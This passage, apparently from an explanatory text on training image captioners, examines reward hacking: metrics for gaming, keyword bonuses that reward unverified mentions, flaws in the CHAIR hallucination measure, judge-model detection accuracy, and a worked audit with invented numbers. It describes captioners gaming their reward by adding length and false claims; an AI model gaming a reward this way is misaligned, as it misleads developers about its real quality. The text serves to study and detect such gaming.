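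Another control tests whether the captioner learned anything from its training images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trains a second model with the same prompts and reward but replaces every training image with a plain grey one, then tests both models on real images. The grey-image model gained essentially nothing on the main task, but on a set of geometry problems it achieved much of the improvement seen with real images. If a captioner trained on grey images gained most of the usual reward, that would suggest captioners mainly learn style from that reward.

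### Failures among outputs whose reward rose

Average reward doesn't show whether the increases went to good outputs or bad ones. Yao and colleagues use two measures for this. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of all outputs after training that an independent judge classifies as gaming the reward. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share among only the outputs that earn a higher reward than the starting model's output for the same input.

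Suppose a developer checks 1,000 outputs and finds that 250 (25%) are bad. The reward rose for 600 of the outputs, and 210 of those (35%) are bad. Of the 400 whose reward did not rise, 40 (10%) are bad. An output is therefore 3.5 times as likely to be bad if its reward rose.

Yao and colleagues found the second rate above the first under several rewards and at both ends of their size range, and conclude that training actively creates failures. The measure's name slightly overstates what it measures, because the formula doesn't check whether the starting model's output was already bad. If 200 of the 600 starting outputs were also bad, training created few of the 210 failures, but if only 60 were, it created at least 150. A developer should therefore have the judge label the outputs from both before and after training.

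The study covers question answering with automatic rewards, not captioning from human preferences. Its judge mostly checked for needless refusals and stock phrases. For captions, a "bad" output could be one with a serious false claim. The researchers expect the same mismatch with human feedback whenever the reward is imperfect, but didn't test this.

### Keyword checks and judge checks

The same researchers tried to improve the reward by checking whether answers used evidence from the image. For the safety questions, they listed about 19 things in each image and counted how many an answer mentioned. The bonus, before weighting, was

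$$1.5\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed things mentioned}}{\text{all listed things}}}$$

An answer that mentioned 5 of the 19 listed things earned 0.77, and one that mentioned all 19 earned 1.5, whether or not its claims about them were true. The reward penalised words that appeared neither on the list nor in the reference answer, but this penalty couldn't catch a false statement that used only words from those two sources.

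| Size of model | Gaming without the keyword check | Gaming with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The test had 320 questions, so each difference is only 7 to 11 answers and could by itself be due to chance. The increase at all four sizes is more convincing.

In training on chart questions, a judge model checked whether the image supported the answer, and gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the reliability of the checks. That is likely, but the tasks also differed. The same judge model later counted the gaming in the chart task, which may have made the improvement look larger.

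### CHAIR and its errors

Measures of hallucination have faults of their own. The best-known measure, CHAIR, has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The earlier caption mentions three objects, one of which, the bench, is not in the image. Its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is therefore 1/3, and it counts as one faulty caption in $\text{CHAIR}_s$. A program finds the objects in a caption by matching words and synonyms, then checks whether they appear in the labels and captions that people wrote for the image.

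Rohrbach and colleagues used CHAIR to show that captioners tuned on CIDEr tend to hallucinate more. They also used it on a captioner trained to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones. That training would have looked harmful on CIDEr alone, which fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but the share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image also fell, from 10.7% to 8.2%.

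CHAIR depends heavily on caption length, as *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) points out. Suppose each object a captioner mentions independently has a 5% chance of being absent from the image. About 14% of captions that mention three objects will then contain an error, compared with 46% of captions that mention twelve, even though the captioner is equally reliable about each object. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ comparisons are therefore fair only between captions of similar length and coverage.

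Many of the errors that CHAIR flags aren't errors at all. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and inspected the hallucinations that CHAIR reported. Over 55% were unjustified, for two main reasons:

- **Word matching:** the program took "passenger" in a description of a seat as a claim that a passenger was there. It found a bowl in "toilet bowl", and counted a car when the caption said there wasn't one.
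- **Incomplete references:** people hadn't mentioned a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under other objects, so CHAIR treated these as absent.

Both problems get worse as captions become more detailed. If CHAIR flags 20 objects and 11 are false alarms, a captioner can improve its score by dropping true details as well as false ones. CHAIR also misses errors that aren't about objects, so it can penalize correct details and overlook real mistakes in the same caption. The audit covers only one captioner and comes from a paper proposing a replacement for CHAIR, but its examples are easy to verify.

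### How well current models find errors

Judge models can check any kind of claim, including the ones CHAIR can't. *HalDec-Bench* tests how well they do this. People labelled about 104,000 sentences from model-written captions as correct or incorrect, with a second round of review, and left out any they couldn't decide on. Each judge scored one sentence at a time, alongside its image, from 0 to 100.

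The table shows the percentage of the time a detector would score a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50. The columns show whose captions the detector was checking, and the average covers eight captioners.

| Detector | ShareGPT4V | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
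| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 68.6 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 62.4 |
| BLIP | 53.5 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 52.0 | 52.6 |

BLIP, the frozen network that Zhang and colleagues' reward model is built on, does little better than guessing. Stronger captioners make fewer errors (in about 6.5% of sentences for GPT-5, compared with 27% for ShareGPT4V), but their errors are harder to find. A detector that works at the start of training may therefore become less reliable as the captioner improves.

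Detectors also tend to miss errors in their own captions. GPT-4o trails Llama 4 by 5 points on ShareGPT4V's captions but by 14 on its own. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 54.2 on its own captions is weaker evidence, since every detector scored poorly on those captions.

When the researchers paired sentences with random images, Llama 4 gave the false sentences a higher probability than the true ones, so false sentences look more plausible as text. Detectors also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were true, even though they had no information about where a sentence came from. Opening sentences are usually general, and the detectors seem to favour that style.

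The weakest areas were the direction an object faces and the number of objects. Averaging two detectors' scores usually helped. On GPT-4o's captions, GPT-5-mini scored 69.7 alone and 73.9 combined with a smaller version of Llama 4. On Gemini 3 Pro's captions, the pair scored only 57.9.

### Why one judge should not both train and evaluate

A captioner trained against a judge learns to write captions that the judge overrates. If the same judge is then used to evaluate the captioner, it overrates those captions again, and its error looks like an improvement in the captioner.

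The earlier model of a reward as true quality plus error, $S = X + Z$, shows how much difference this makes. Let a second judge give the score $S' = X + Z'$. If a caption scores $s$ points above average with the first judge, and everything is normally distributed, the second judge's score is on average above its own mean by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z')}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

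In the earlier example with equal variances, a reported gain of 2 points is a true gain of 1. We now assume that the second judge's error has the same variance too.

| Evaluator | Gain reported |
|---|---|
| The same judge | 2.0 |
| A judge whose errors correlate 0.5 with the first judge's | 1.5 |
| A judge with independent errors | 1.0 |

A second judge from the same family probably belongs in the middle row. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that models and their evaluators can also develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other during training. Gemini had both roles in *ClaimDiff-RL*, so its error counts couldn't rule this out.

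The same applies to simple measures such as CHAIR. Li, Fan and colleagues used it both to label the captions for their new scoring layer and to measure the layer's success. They acknowledge that the improvement is a reduction in mentions of absent MSCOCO objects, not in overall unfaithfulness.

A second judge loses some of its independence if developers keep using it to choose among training runs, because they tend to choose the runs that it overrates. A final check should use images and raters that were not involved in those choices.

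### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a captioner against a reward model learned from human votes, and saves it after 200 and 400 steps. The starting captioner and the two saved versions describe the same 500 unseen images. A judge model from a different family checks every claim. People list 12 important facts for each image, and recall is the share of those facts that a caption includes. In blind comparisons, raters choose between each saved version's captions and the starting captioner's.

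| Measure | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Words per caption | 90 | 120 | 190 |
| Claims per caption | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Claim precision | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| False claims per caption | 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Recall of important facts | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Preferred to the starting caption | | 64% | 57% |

At step 200, the captions are longer, but they cover more of the important facts, and a slightly larger share of their claims is true. From step 200 to step 400, the reward rises by another 0.8 and each caption gains 70 words and seven claims. Recall hardly changes, while the number of false claims more than triples.

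Raters still prefer the step-400 captions to the original ones, so a developer who relied only on votes between the first and last versions would have wrongly recorded a success. This preference fits the earlier evidence that people reward detail and miss some of the errors in it.

For each trained version of the captioner, the developer then has two people check the 50 captions with the highest reward and 50 chosen at random from the rest. They see the captions in mixed order, without the scores, and mark whether each claim matches the image.

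| Captions with a serious false claim | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 9 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Random | 10 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

At step 200, the highest-scoring captions are about as accurate as the rest, so a high reward doesn't indicate whether a caption is true or false. At step 400, they are worse by 26 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. The reward model is now rewarding the errors, or something that comes with them, such as length.

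To measure how many errors the checkers miss, the developer also plants 50 known errors in other captions and mixes these captions in with the rest. If the checkers find 40, they miss about one error in five. The counts above are then probably too low, but the comparison between groups still holds unless checkers miss a larger share of the errors in one group. They are likely to miss more in long captions, so the planted errors should appear in captions of every length.

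The developer should go back to the step-200 captioner. Training it further against the same reward model would probably repeat the decline, so the developer should first collect new comparisons that include step-400 captions, with the false claims marked, and retrain the reward model on them. The retrained model should rank corrected versions of those captions above the originals, even when the correction makes the caption shorter.

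The 1,000 preference votes would take about 39 hours at CapArena's pace of 142 seconds per vote. The claim checks cover only 200 captions, but they, not the votes, show that the highest rewards go to false captions.
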